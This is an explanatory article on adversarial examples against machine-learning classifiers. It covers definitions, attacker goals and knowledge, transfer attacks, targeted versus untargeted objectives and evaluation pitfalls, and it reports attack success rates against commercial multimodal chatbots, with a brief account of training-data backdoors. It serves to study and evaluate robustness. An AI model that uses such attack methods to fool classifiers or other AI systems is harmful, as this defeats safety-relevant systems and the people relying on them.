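# Adversarial examples: attacker goals, small-change threat models, and the road-sign and insurance scenarios

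## What adversarial examples and threat models are

An adversarial example is an input designed to cause a machine-learning model to make a mistake. Writers usually explain why this matters with two scenarios. In one, someone puts stickers on a stop sign, and a self-driving car's camera software labels it a speed-limit sign. In the other, a car owner alters a photo before sending it to an insurer whose software assesses damage from pictures.

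The study of such inputs is part of adversarial machine learning, which also covers tampering with a model's training data and extracting private information from a trained model. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counted more than 11,000 references on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. Much of the work on images concerns classifiers, models that assign an input to one of a fixed set of classes.

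### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a grid of pixels. A computer stores each pixel as one number for its brightness or, in colour, as three numbers for red, green and blue. The handwritten digits in MNIST, a dataset researchers have long used to test classifiers, measure 28 by 28 pixels, so each digit is a list of 784 numbers. A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, is a list of 150,528 numbers. The stored values run from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide them by 255 to get numbers between 0 and 1. A small change to an image is a small change to some or all of these numbers, and it need not look to a person like a change in the scene.

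A classifier is a function from these lists to labels. It computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and outputs the class with the highest logit as the label. The softmax formula turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Suppose a road-sign classifier with three classes is given a photo of a stop sign. It computes a logit of 4 for "stop", 1 for "speed limit" and 0 for "give way", which gives probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. If someone alters the photo so that the logits become 2, 3 and 0, "speed limit" has a probability of 0.705 and "stop" has 0.259, so the label changes to "speed limit". The label changes once another logit exceeds the one for "stop", even if the "stop" logit has not dropped much.

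The loss measures how wrong the output is for a given label. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the correct class, which is 0.07 for the first stop-sign photo and 1.35 for the altered one. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes when that value changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs, the gradient of the score is the list of weights. A neural network stacks many weighted sums with non-linear steps between them, and software computes its gradient layer by layer with the chain rule of calculus.

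During training, the images stay fixed while an algorithm adjusts the network's weights step by step to lower the loss. An attacker who has the finished network can use the same method to raise the loss, keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the image.

Developers judge a classifier by its accuracy on a test set of images that come from the same source as its training data but were not used in training. The lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) described two ways an attacker can make this measure misleading. The attacker can choose inputs unlike any from that source, or search for one input that causes a mistake and send it every time. Even 99% test accuracy therefore gives little assurance against an attacker who searches for the inputs the classifier gets wrong.

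### Spam filters, PDF files and ostriches

People were evading classifiers well before neural networks became good at recognising images. Vassilev and colleagues date the earliest known instances to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, but evasion became a practical problem with email. Statistical spam filters worked well at first. Spammers then learned to insert innocent words and break up telltale ones with stray punctuation, and when the filters caught up, the spammers switched to other tricks.

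*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described this as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The classifier was a naive Bayes spam filter, which scores each feature of a message by how much more common it is in spam than in ordinary mail, and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of alterations that brings the total below the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than the message earns, since an email that no longer sells the product is useless. In experiments on spam, a filter that anticipated this behaviour could greatly outperform one trained in the standard way.

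Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knows the filter completely. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called that unrealistic. Their attacker starts with only one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and can submit others to see whether they pass. The attacker doesn't need to reconstruct the whole filter, only to find a message that passes with little change from the one they want to send. For linear filters with continuous features, Lowd and Meek proved that the attacker can get as close as desired to the smallest change that works, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. When features are yes-or-no (a word is present or absent) and every change counts equally, their algorithm finds a change at most twice as large as the smallest one.

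These results concerned simple models. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, extended evasion to non-linear classifiers using the gradient. Their procedure starts from the malicious input and takes small steps in the direction that most lowers the classifier's "malicious" score, while staying within a preset distance of the start. In one example, they trained a linear classifier on 100 images to tell 3s from 7s, then changed a 3 by at most 5,000 grey levels in total across its 784 pixels. The classifier labelled the result a 7, although it only weakly resembled one.

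Their more practical test was malware in PDF files. The classifiers worked from counts of about 100 keywords in a file's structure, and the attacker could only add keywords, because deleting an object tends to corrupt the file. A linear classifier, with its threshold set to raise false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files, missed almost every malicious file after five to ten additions. Neural networks looked much more resistant, but much of that resistance came from a weakness in the attack. Far from the boundary between the classes, a network's score can be nearly flat, so the gradient is close to zero and the search fails to start. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the malicious file towards the keyword counts of harmless ones, the networks failed much more often. Vassilev and colleagues describe many later defences that also did well against weak attacks and then failed against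 stronger ones.

At the end of 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, a paper about how neural networks behave rather than about security. They asked whether a picture very close to a correctly classified one always gets the same label. For a given image and a label of their choice, they searched for the smallest change that makes the classifier assign that label while keeping every pixel value within its valid range. They did this for several networks, including AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, and for each image they tried they found a changed version that a person could hardly tell from the original. In their best-known illustration, AlexNet labels every altered picture "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 such pictures was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two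 of the 255 brightness steps.

Random noise does much less damage than computed changes. On MNIST, the classifier still got 51% of the digits right under noise so heavy that they were hardly readable, while computed changes about one sixteenth as large brought accuracy to zero. Szegedy and colleagues described the harmful images as low-probability pockets that random sampling around an image rarely hits, which may explain why ordinary testing had not found them. Goodfellow adds that until about 2013 image classifiers made so many errors on ordinary pictures that one more kind of error attracted little interest.

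The paper's other finding has mattered more for security. Changes computed for one network often caused errors in a different one, even when the two were trained on separate sets of images. The error rate varied widely and reached 87.1% between two linear classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues also tested two MNIST networks that made no mistakes on their training images. Altered images built on the larger network gave the smaller one an error rate of 20.3%, and those built on the smaller network gave the larger one a rate of 6.6%.

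According to Goodfellow, a co-author of the ostrich paper, Biggio and colleagues and Szegedy and colleagues developed their gradient attacks at roughly the same time, and Biggio's were published first. Vassilev and colleagues treat the two discoveries as independent. The next year, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) stressed a result from the original experiments that readers had tended to overlook. Simple linear models have the same weakness, so it is not peculiar to deep networks.

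### Two definitions and four hard cases

Many papers still use the term in the narrow sense that came from the ostrich pictures, where an adversarial example is a slightly changed copy of an input that the model gets right. Suppose an image x has the correct label y, and the classifier f gives f(x) = y. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if the perturbation δ is small by some agreed measure and f(x + δ) ≠ y. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with a definition of this kind. The narrow sense is especially common in mathematical work, because researchers can prove theorems about a condition on the size of δ.

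Goodfellow, who coined the term while helping to write the 2013 paper, now prefers to define it more broadly, as any input with which an attacker deliberately tries to make the model go wrong. This definition doesn't require a small change or a clean original. Mistakes are judged against correct behaviour. Human perception is often the best available guide to correct behaviour, but it doesn't define it, since people also fall for optical illusions. The attacker also need not succeed. If only successful attempts counted, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition and nobody could use it to measure progress. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopted the same definition in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* because, for security, what matters about such an input is that an adversary supplied it.

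The two definitions give the same result for the ostriches but differ on less clear-cut cases, some of which are close to the road-sign and insurance scenarios.

The first is an ordinary photo that the model gets wrong. Goodfellow once photographed an apple in a mesh bag with a phone, and a leading vision model returned a single tag for it, "material". This is not an adversarial example under the narrow definition, because there was no correctly handled original and nobody altered a pixel, but it is under the broad one, because Goodfellow had deliberately looked for a context that would trip the model. If a shopper had taken the same picture without that purpose, the error would be an ordinary one. Under the broad definition, then, adversarial examples cannot be recognised from the image alone, because their origin matters too. But this definition fits the way attackers can work. Gilmer and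 colleagues collected cases in which users of a smartphone app for recognising hot dogs got it to make errors with ordinary objects such as a granola bar and a traffic cone, presumably without any expertise in machine learning.

Suppose someone generates an image that looks to people like pure static, and a classifier labels it "television" with high confidence. The narrow definition excludes this case because there is no original image. The broad definition leaves it open because the correct answer is unclear. A classifier with a fixed list of classes has to return one of them, and if none applies, "television" is no more wrong than "ostrich". The stronger objection is to the high confidence. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest whose rules deal with this problem. A model labels each picture as bird or bicycle, or abstains. Attackers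 may submit any picture, but it counts only if all human judges agree that it plainly shows one of the two, so static would not count. A single confident mistake on a picture that counts breaks the defence. Requiring the judges to agree makes the verdict clear, but it excludes inputs that a deployed system may well receive.

In a quick web search, Gilmer and colleagues found many vendors selling shirts with road signs on them. If a classifier's job is to name the sign in a cropped picture, "stop" is arguably the right answer for a shirt printed with a stop sign. If its job is to tell a car where it must stop, the same output is a mistake. Under the broad definition, the shirt is an adversarial example only in the second case, and only if the wearer or printer intended the mistake. A pedestrian who just likes the design causes it by accident. The narrow definition does not cover the shirt,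 since nobody has perturbed an image that the model handled correctly.

The last case is a forged photo that the classifier reads correctly. A claimant edits a dent into a picture of an undamaged bumper, and the insurer's classifier reports a dented bumper, as would an adjuster who looked at the same picture. The picture misrepresents the car, but if the classifier's task is to describe pictures, this is forged evidence that neither definition covers. Suppose the insurer also runs a program to spot edited photos, and the claimant has worked on the image until that program passes it. The attacker has then caused that program to make a mistake, so the photo is an adversarial example against it under the broad definition. Gilmer and colleagues assume in their framework that the attacker succeeds by causing a labelling error, and they warn that the framework may be missing something important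 about the system if an attacker can reach the same end more easily without one.

The broad definition is the better starting point for security questions because real attackers have no reason to limit themselves to the narrow one. But since almost any input may count under the broad definition, a claim that a classifier withstands adversarial examples is meaningless until we specify which inputs the attacker may use.

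### What the attacker wants and knows

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Biggio and colleagues already described their attacker in these terms.

An attacker's goal can be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a specific one chosen in advance (a targeted attack). In Goodfellow's example, an intruder at a door with face recognition must be mistaken for someone who has access, so an arbitrary error isn't enough. Attackers may also care how wrong the model is. Biggio and colleagues had their attacker aim for a confident error, reasoning that a defender could catch a file that barely crosses the decision boundary by moving the threshold slightly.

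Threat models differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its architecture and trained weights, and can compute exact gradients. Few real attackers have this much access, so researchers use the assumption mainly to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most submit inputs and look at the outputs. If the system returns logits or probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient from how the scores change, but if it returns only the final label, the attacker has to probe the boundary where the label changes. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Gray-box attacks fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. Goodfellow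 complained that papers used "black box" for quite different amounts of access.

An attacker with no access to the target can still use a transfer attack, which exploits the cross-network errors that Szegedy and colleagues saw. The attacker trains a substitute model, builds adversarial examples on it with full white-box knowledge, and uses them on the real target. Biggio and colleagues tried a version of this on their PDF classifiers. They trained a substitute on 100 files labelled by the target, a fifth of the size of the original training set, and the attack did only slightly worse than one with full knowledge of the target. Without such labels the attack is less reliable, but building the input against several substitutes at once makes success more likely. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues that Goodfellow reproduces, images optimised against four networks together reduced the accuracy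 of a fifth network, which was not used in the optimisation, to between 0% and 6%. The changes in that experiment averaged about 17 of 255 brightness steps, roughly ten times those in the ostrich pictures, so the result does not show that barely visible changes transfer equally well.

It also matters whether the attacker or the defender moves first, and papers often leave this unstated. If the attacker has to commit to a method first, the defender can collect examples of it, train on them and usually win. Defence is extremely difficult when the defender has to commit first and the attacker can study the result. Goodfellow gives this as the main reason the problem remained unsolved. White-box evaluations assume that the defender moves first.

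### What the attacker may change

The last part of a threat model is the attacker's capability, which determines what kind of example they can produce. The malware writer in the PDF experiment could add keywords but not remove them. For images, researchers often state the limit as a budget, a maximum distance between the original and the altered picture. Gilmer and colleagues asked the more basic questions of whether there is an original and who chooses it, and arrived at five action spaces.

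- With an indistinguishable perturbation, the attacker receives a starting input at random and may change it only in ways that a person cannot detect. The ostrich pictures are the standard laboratory example. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service in which an attacker would have to work under this restriction and found no compelling one.
- With a content-preserving perturbation, the attacker again has to start from a given input but may change it visibly so long as its content survives. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that recognises the broadcast. Cropping the picture or filming it off a television screen is fine, because the viewers want to see the fight and will put up with a good deal.
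- A non-suspicious input may be anything at all, provided that it looks or sounds genuine to a person. Suppose several people are banned from a building where cameras compare faces with a list and guards watch for odd behaviour. Any one of the group may try, in any disguise that still looks like a real, mostly uncovered face.
- A content-constrained input may also be anything, provided that it carries a certain payload. Senders of spam put their advertisement into an image that they draw from scratch to defeat the filter. It does not have to look innocent, but it does have to advertise. Malware that must still run after the author has rewritten it belongs here too.
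- Unconstrained input leaves the attacker free. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone by its face recognition can hold up whatever works, as no one else is watching.

In any of these five action spaces, an attacker who has to work with physical objects can use only shapes that someone can make and changes that remain in the camera's image.

The cases in the list differ in whether a person is present and whose side that person is on, which a single word like "subtle" would obscure. The boxing fans are on the attacker's side, the guards are not, and nobody is present in the phone case. The road-sign and insurance scenarios do not fit a single category, and neither requires a change that nobody could see. Stickers on a stop sign count as a content-preserving perturbation if human drivers must still recognise the sign, but if the attacker does not mind what drivers notice, there is almost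 no constraint. A doctored claim photo resembles a non-suspicious input, because the claimant can choose what to photograph and only has to avoid arousing doubt.

### Where the attacks sit in NIST's taxonomy

The NIST document AI 100-2 E2025 is meant to give machine-learning researchers and computer-security staff a shared vocabulary. It separates predictive systems, such as image classifiers, from generative ones, such as chatbots, and sorts the attacks on each by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Attackers of predictive systems have three main goals: to break a service's availability, violate its integrity, or compromise privacy.

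The document classifies adversarial examples as evasion (NISTAML.022), a violation of integrity at the deployment stage, when the model is in use. Evasion requires control over the data that the model receives. Black-box evasion has its own identifier, NISTAML.025, and requires query access. Targeted and untargeted attacks do not have separate classes. The document lists stickers on road signs under white-box evasion as a physically realisable attack, along with printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition.

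Attacks that look the same from the street can happen at different stages. In a backdoor attack, which NIST also counts as a violation of integrity, the attacker adds images with a chosen pattern, such as a small white square, to the training data so that the finished model gives the attacker's label whenever the pattern appears. A sticker on a sign could trigger such a backdoor, or it could be an adversarial example against a model that nobody has tampered with. Securing the training data helps against the backdoor but not against evasion.

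The document's definition of an adversarial example is not entirely consistent. Its glossary calls one a modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehaviour. This drops the requirement that the change be small, but still assumes an original sample and counts only successes. The cases it lists as real-world evasion go further. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to get past its checks and fraudulently claim unemployment benefits. People wore masks or presented deepfakes or pictures of someone else. Many of these attempts are plain impersonation, with no original sample to modify, and count as adversarial examples only under the broad definition. The other main case is a commercial detector of phishing pages. Researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain.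 They checked the 100 by hand and found that the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

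## Untargeted and targeted attacks

A figure for how well a classifier resists attack means little unless the reader knows whether the attacker would settle for any wrong label or needed a particular one. In symbols, an untargeted attack on an image x, which the classifier f correctly labels y, succeeds if the attacker finds a perturbation δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y.

In a targeted attack, the attacker first picks a label t other than y, and succeeds only if

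f(x + δ) = t.

Both attackers must keep the pixel values valid and δ within the budget ε. In most of the experiments below, ε limits the L-infinity distance, the largest change to any single value.

### Losses and margins

An untargeted attacker raises the loss on the true label, L(f(x + δ), y), while a targeted attacker lowers the loss on the label they want the model to output, L(f(x + δ), t).

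Untargeted and targeted attacks push the image in different directions. Suppose a classifier gives a photo of a stop sign logits of 5 for "stop", 4 for "yield" and 1 for "speed limit", or probabilities of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. An untargeted attack can follow the gradient of the loss on "stop", which combines a push that raises "yield" relative to "stop" and one that raises "speed limit" relative to "stop". Each push is weighted by the current probability of the class it raises, so the push towards "yield" has 20 times the weight of the other. A targeted attack aiming for "speed limit" has to raise that logit relative to both of the others, and most of the weight falls on raising it relative to "stop", which has the highest probability.

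Attackers can also leave the probabilities out and compare logits directly. If Z_i is the logit of class i on the altered image, the targeted attacker tries to make the margin

Z_t − (largest Z_i among the other classes)

positive. The untargeted attacker does the same with the largest logit of any wrong class minus Z_y. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compared seven such objectives on handwritten digits. Among those that always found an adversarial example, cross-entropy needed the largest changes. With random targets, its average Euclidean distortion (the square root of the summed squared changes) was 4.35, against 3.47 for the logit margin.

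Cross-entropy has a more serious weakness when the logits are very large. Multiplying all the logits in the stop-sign example by 1,000 leaves the label unchanged, but the probability of "stop" then rounds to 1 and the gradient of the loss rounds to 0. An attacker who follows that gradient makes no progress, although the classifier is no safer than before. Something similar happened with defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found that it had raised the average total size of the logits from 5.8 to 482. Their attack, which used the margin, succeeded on every image.

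The same problem came up later in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which tested a defended classifier on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photos in ten classes. The classifier's robust accuracy, the share of test images it still classified correctly under attack, was 79.67% against a cross-entropy attack and 41.16% against a targeted margin attack. In their untargeted version of the margin, Croce and Hein divide it by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. For the stop sign this gives (5 − 4) / (5 − 1) = 0.25, and multiplying all the logits by 1,000 doesn't change the result.

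Carlini and Wagner also let the attacker require a margin of at least κ, rather than any margin above zero. The resulting images need larger changes, but they are more likely to fool other models. Between two digit classifiers trained on separate halves of the data, the share of images that fooled the second model rose steadily with κ and was close to 100% at κ = 20. When the second model used defensive distillation, a similar share required κ = 40.

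### The nearest wrong class

A linear road-sign classifier illustrates how the attacker's goal affects the size of the change. Each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so the difference between two logits is also a weighted sum, whose weights are the differences between the two classes' weights. If the attacker may change every value by up to ε, the best way to raise "yield" against "stop" is to add ε wherever the "yield" weight is larger and subtract ε wherever it is smaller. As long as no pixel reaches the end of its range, this closes the gap between the logits by ε times the sum of the absolute weight differences, called their L1 norm. Suppose that this sum, measured against "stop", is 50 for "yield" and 80 for "speed limit".

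"Yield" starts 1 behind "stop" and catches up at ε = 1/50 = 0.02, about 5 of the 255 brightness steps. "Speed limit" starts 4 behind and needs at least 4/80 = 0.05, almost 13 steps. It may need more, because it must also beat "yield", and the pixel changes that help it most against "stop" may raise "yield" too. Many tests on CIFAR-10 use a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. With that budget, the attacker can put "yield" 0.57 ahead of "stop" but cannot bring "speed limit" closer than 1.49 behind it. The classifier is therefore vulnerable to the untargeted attack but withstands the one aimed at "speed limit".

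The smallest change that causes any error is always the smallest of the changes needed for the individual targets, because the possible targets are exactly the wrong labels. In the example, the two smallest changes are 0.02 and at least 0.05, so the smallest untargeted change is 0.02. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a quicker but often less accurate alternative to running a targeted attack for every target and keeping the closest result.

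They reported three ways of choosing the target rather than running untargeted attacks in the usual sense. The best case for the attacker is the wrong class that takes the smallest change, the worst case is the one that takes the largest, and the average case is a wrong class picked at random. They applied these to undefended classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photos in 1,000 classes. The table gives the average size of the change their attacks needed. L0 here means the number of pixels changed.

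| Dataset | Distance | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L-infinity | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| MNIST | Euclidean | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| MNIST | L0 | 8.5 | 16 | 33 |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | L0 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| ImageNet | L-infinity | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| ImageNet | Euclidean | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
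| ImageNet | L0 | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |

Under L-infinity, the hardest target requires a change only about two to two and a half times as large as the easiest. The average change needed for the hardest target is still well below 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so an attacker with that limit and full access to an undefended model can usually produce any label they choose. The attacker's goal matters much more when they can change only a few pixels. On ImageNet, the hardest target required changing 5,200 pixels, which is over 100 times as many as the easiest but still under 6% of the image.

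The CIFAR-10 classifier was right only 80% of the time, and an image it already gets wrong needs no change in the best case, which lowers the best-case averages in that column. For ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner tried 100 random targets per image instead of all 999, so the true best case may need a smaller change than the table shows, and the true worst case a larger one.

### Four goals, and two more for detectors

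Papernot and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, divided the attacker's aims more finely, in order of increasing difficulty.

- Confidence reduction makes the classifier less sure of its answer without necessarily changing the label.
- Misclassification is the untargeted goal, any label other than the original one.
- Targeted misclassification means producing some input, of whatever kind, that receives a chosen label.
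- Source/target misclassification means taking a particular input and getting a chosen label for it. Papernot and colleagues' own saliency-map attack does this with large changes to a few pixels.

The third and fourth goals differ in where the attacker starts. Producing static that a classifier labels "television" is an example of the third, because the static had no correct label to begin with. Making a classifier read a particular stop sign as a speed limit sign is an example of the fourth. Later papers mostly use "targeted" for the fourth goal, as in f(x + δ) = t with a given x.

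Reducing confidence is often enough to defeat a system that acts only above some threshold, such as an object detector. A detector has to find the objects in a scene as well as name them, so it outputs boxes, each with a confidence that it contains an object and a probability for each class. *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) therefore studies two attacks that don't apply to a plain classifier. A hiding attack makes the detector miss an object that is there, and an appearing attack makes it report an object of the attacker's choice where there is none. The attacker can hide a stop sign by pushing either the box confidence or the probability of "stop" below the detector's threshold, without making the detector assign another label.

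*Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) lists hiding and appearing attacks alongside untargeted and targeted attacks on a traffic-sign detector. In its untargeted attack, the detector must still detect a traffic sign but classify it as the wrong one, so the attacker has to remove the features of the correct class while keeping those of signs in general. The appearing attack starts from a blank image and is close to Papernot and colleagues' third goal, targeted misclassification.

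The definition of an appearing attack needs one more condition, because holding up a genuine stop sign also makes a detector report a stop sign. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) requires that people neither see the target sign in the object nor find the object out of place. In its user study, 21% of participants took the paper's own generated object for a normal sign, while 68% recognised a rival attack that included the word "STOP" as a stop sign.

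The rest of the system affects which of the two goals is harder. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found that commercial sign-recognition systems commonly remember a sign until the car has passed it. A hiding attack then has to work whenever the system could detect the sign, while an appearing attack has to work only once.

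### When any error will do

ImageNet's 1,000 classes include more than 100 breeds of dog. If an attacker changes a photo so that the classifier confuses one terrier with another, an untargeted evaluation counts this as a full success, though the error would probably hurt no one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a 2018 re-examination of published defences, chose its attacks according to the number of classes. It used untargeted attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each, and attacks with random targets on ImageNet. Its reasoning was that targeted success is a more meaningful measure of an attack, but that robustness to untargeted attacks is harder for a defender to show.

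For many real attackers, though, any error is enough. Gilmer and colleagues class the illegal boxing stream as untargeted, because the streamer only needs the software to stop recognising the broadcast. The same holds for someone trying to get compromising pictures of another person past a social network's filter. Spam is also untargeted, but a spam filter has only two possible outputs, so targeted and untargeted attacks on it are the same. The spammer still needs spam to be classified as ordinary mail, since the opposite error doesn't help them.

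Attackers can often succeed with any of several labels. A person banned from a building needs the cameras to match them with nobody on the ban list, while an intruder at a door with a list of permitted people can pass as any of them. The smallest sufficient change is then the smallest one that produces any label useful to the attacker. Its size lies between the untargeted distance and the distance to any single one of those labels.

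In the road-sign example, a budget of 0.02 is enough to make the linear classifier err, but it outputs "yield", at which a car should still slow down and give way. An attacker who wants the car to drive straight through may need the classifier to output "speed limit", which takes a budget of 0.05 or more. An untargeted test at 8/255 (about 0.03) would correctly record this photo as a classifier failure, but that result would overstate what the attacker could make the car do.

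### Hardness inversion

Every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted attack, so robust accuracy under a perfect untargeted attack can't be higher than under a targeted attack with the same budget and knowledge. Some papers have nevertheless reported higher robustness against untargeted attacks. Gilmer and colleagues call this hardness inversion, meaning that reported robustness is higher against the attacker with the easier task. They also use the term when a model seems to resist white-box attacks better than black-box ones. Papers differ on which attack they call more powerful. Carlini and Wagner call untargeted attacks less powerful because they achieve less, while Gilmer and colleagues call the untargeted attacker more powerful because more outcomes count as a success.

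If a targeted attack succeeds more often than an untargeted one, the test was faulty. Anyone could submit the targeted attack's images as untargeted ones and get a lower robust accuracy than the paper reported. A likely cause is that the untargeted search got stuck in a local optimum, where every small step makes the attack worse although better points exist further away. Flat gradients from oversized logits can have the same effect.

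A sound test should find a model less accurate when any error counts as a success for the attacker than when the attacker must cause a specific one. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports this order for a model trained on adversarial examples, which got about 85% right when the attacker aimed at the least likely class, 81% for a random class and 55% when any error counted. Doubling the number of attack steps from 500 to 1,000 hardly changed these figures. The order alone does not prove that the test was strong enough, because the targeted and untargeted attacks may be weak by similar amounts, and Gilmer and colleagues warn that such checks may not suffice.

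In theory, a single untargeted attack should find an error whenever a targeted attack on any of the wrong classes would. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, notes that running a separate targeted attack on each wrong class sometimes works better in practice. Many untargeted attacks lower the model's confidence in the correct class, while many targeted attacks raise its confidence in another, so the guidelines recommend trying both.

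In the linear classifier, an untargeted search can start in the wrong direction. If the weight differences for "yield" had an L1 size of 10 instead of 50, "yield" would need ε = 0.1, and "speed limit", at 0.05, would be the nearest wrong class. The cross-entropy gradient would still weight the "yield" direction 20 times as heavily as the "speed limit" direction. Even after accounting for the size of the weight differences, the "yield" part of the gradient would be about two and a half times as large, so the search would first move mainly towards the more distant class. An attack targeting "speed limit" would avoid this problem.

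Croce and Hein compared one untargeted margin attack, restarted from five random points, with targeted attacks on the nine wrong classes that had the highest logits. They counted an image as broken if any of the nine worked. Outside MNIST, the targeted runs gave the lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 cases. The difference was only one to three percentage points for many models, but about 12 for three CIFAR-10 defences. The papers behind those three defences had reported robust accuracies between 57% and 69%, which Croce and Hein's full set of attacks reduced to between 34% and 37%. On MNIST, the untargeted attack more often gave the lower figure. The comparison is not quite even, since nine runs take more computation than five, but the lowest figure is the relevant one for judging how robust a model is.

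### The two goals on recent models

For an attacker who has no access to the target model, the gap between untargeted and targeted attacks is much wider than in Carlini and Wagner's table. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) tested a standard transfer attack on ImageNet with random targets and a budget of 16/255, about 0.063. Two other networks gave the chosen label to only 0.2% and 0.6% of the images built on an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used classifier. Building the images on a network trained to resist attacks raised these rates to 2.7% and 5.2%.

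Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran the same basic attack untargeted, with the same budget and also using a ResNet-50 as the source model. It caused errors in 28.1% of cases on one network and 37.4% on another, both from the same families as the two targets in *The Scissors Effect*. The comparison is rough because the image sets and settings differ, but the gap between under 1% and about 30% is too large for those differences to explain.

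Untargeted success rates can also include mistakes the attack did not cause. Wang, Ge and colleagues count every wrong label on an altered image as a success for the attacker. Their weakest attacks scored around 40% against a model trained on adversarial examples, but only about 10% against several undefended models. The defended model would probably have made many of those errors without an attack. A similarly trained ImageNet model in Croce and Hein's tests misclassified 36.6% of unaltered images. Targeted success rates are barely affected, because an ordinary mistake seldom produces the attacker's chosen label. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) addresses the problem by testing only images that every model involved classifies correctly before the attack, and by including targeted attacks at 16/255 as a control for the bias of the untargeted measure. It also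 uses targeted attacks at 4/255 as a deliberately over-strict stress test.

Methods designed for targeted transfer have made it much more effective. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) reports an average success rate of 49.7% for random targets, again with changes of at most 16 brightness steps. The same technique raised the average for a cross-entropy attack built on an older network from 0.2% to 10.2%. Targeted attacks take more computation, so Wang, Ge and colleagues allow them 300 iterations, compared with 10 for untargeted attacks.

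The success of a targeted attack depends heavily on the target class. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) used a single public model to attack seven classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photos. On average, the attack produced the label "bicycle" in 93.6% of cases but "road" in only 40.5%. The paper attributes this gap to classifiers recognising some classes by colours or broad, smooth patterns, which a small perturbation can hardly imitate. Success also depended on the model attacked, and for "road" it ranged from 14.6% on one network to 93.1% on another.

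Chatbots that accept pictures have no fixed list of labels, so researchers have to redefine both goals. In *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked commercial models to describe an altered picture in one sentence. A second model scored how similar this description was to that of another picture, from 0 to 1. The targeted attack succeeded if the score against a chosen target picture was above 0.5, and the untargeted attack succeeded if the score against the original picture was below 0.5. Li and colleagues built the altered pictures using three public models, with a budget of 16/255. The table shows their success rates in per cent on photos from ImageNet and from Flickr30K, a set of photos with human-written captions.

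| Model | ImageNet, targeted | ImageNet, untargeted | Flickr30K, targeted | Flickr30K, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.0 | 99.2 | 24.8 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 98.7 | 23.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemini-2.0 | 78.9 | 97.6 | 12.9 | 38.0 |
| Claude-3.5 | 8.2 | 66.7 | 15.5 | 65.2 |

The untargeted goal was easier in every case, and on Claude-3.5 the difference was very large. Part of that gap may come from how Li and colleagues measured success. An older attack that reached its target on Claude-3.5 0.1% of the time scored 36.1% as an untargeted attack, and some of those cases may be two differently worded descriptions of the same scene. Li and colleagues suggest that the Flickr30K results are lower because each photo has five captions that emphasise different things. This could explain the drop in targeted success, but a poorer match with the captions should make untargeted success easier,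 and that fell as well.

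## Changing every pixel a little: the L-infinity threat model

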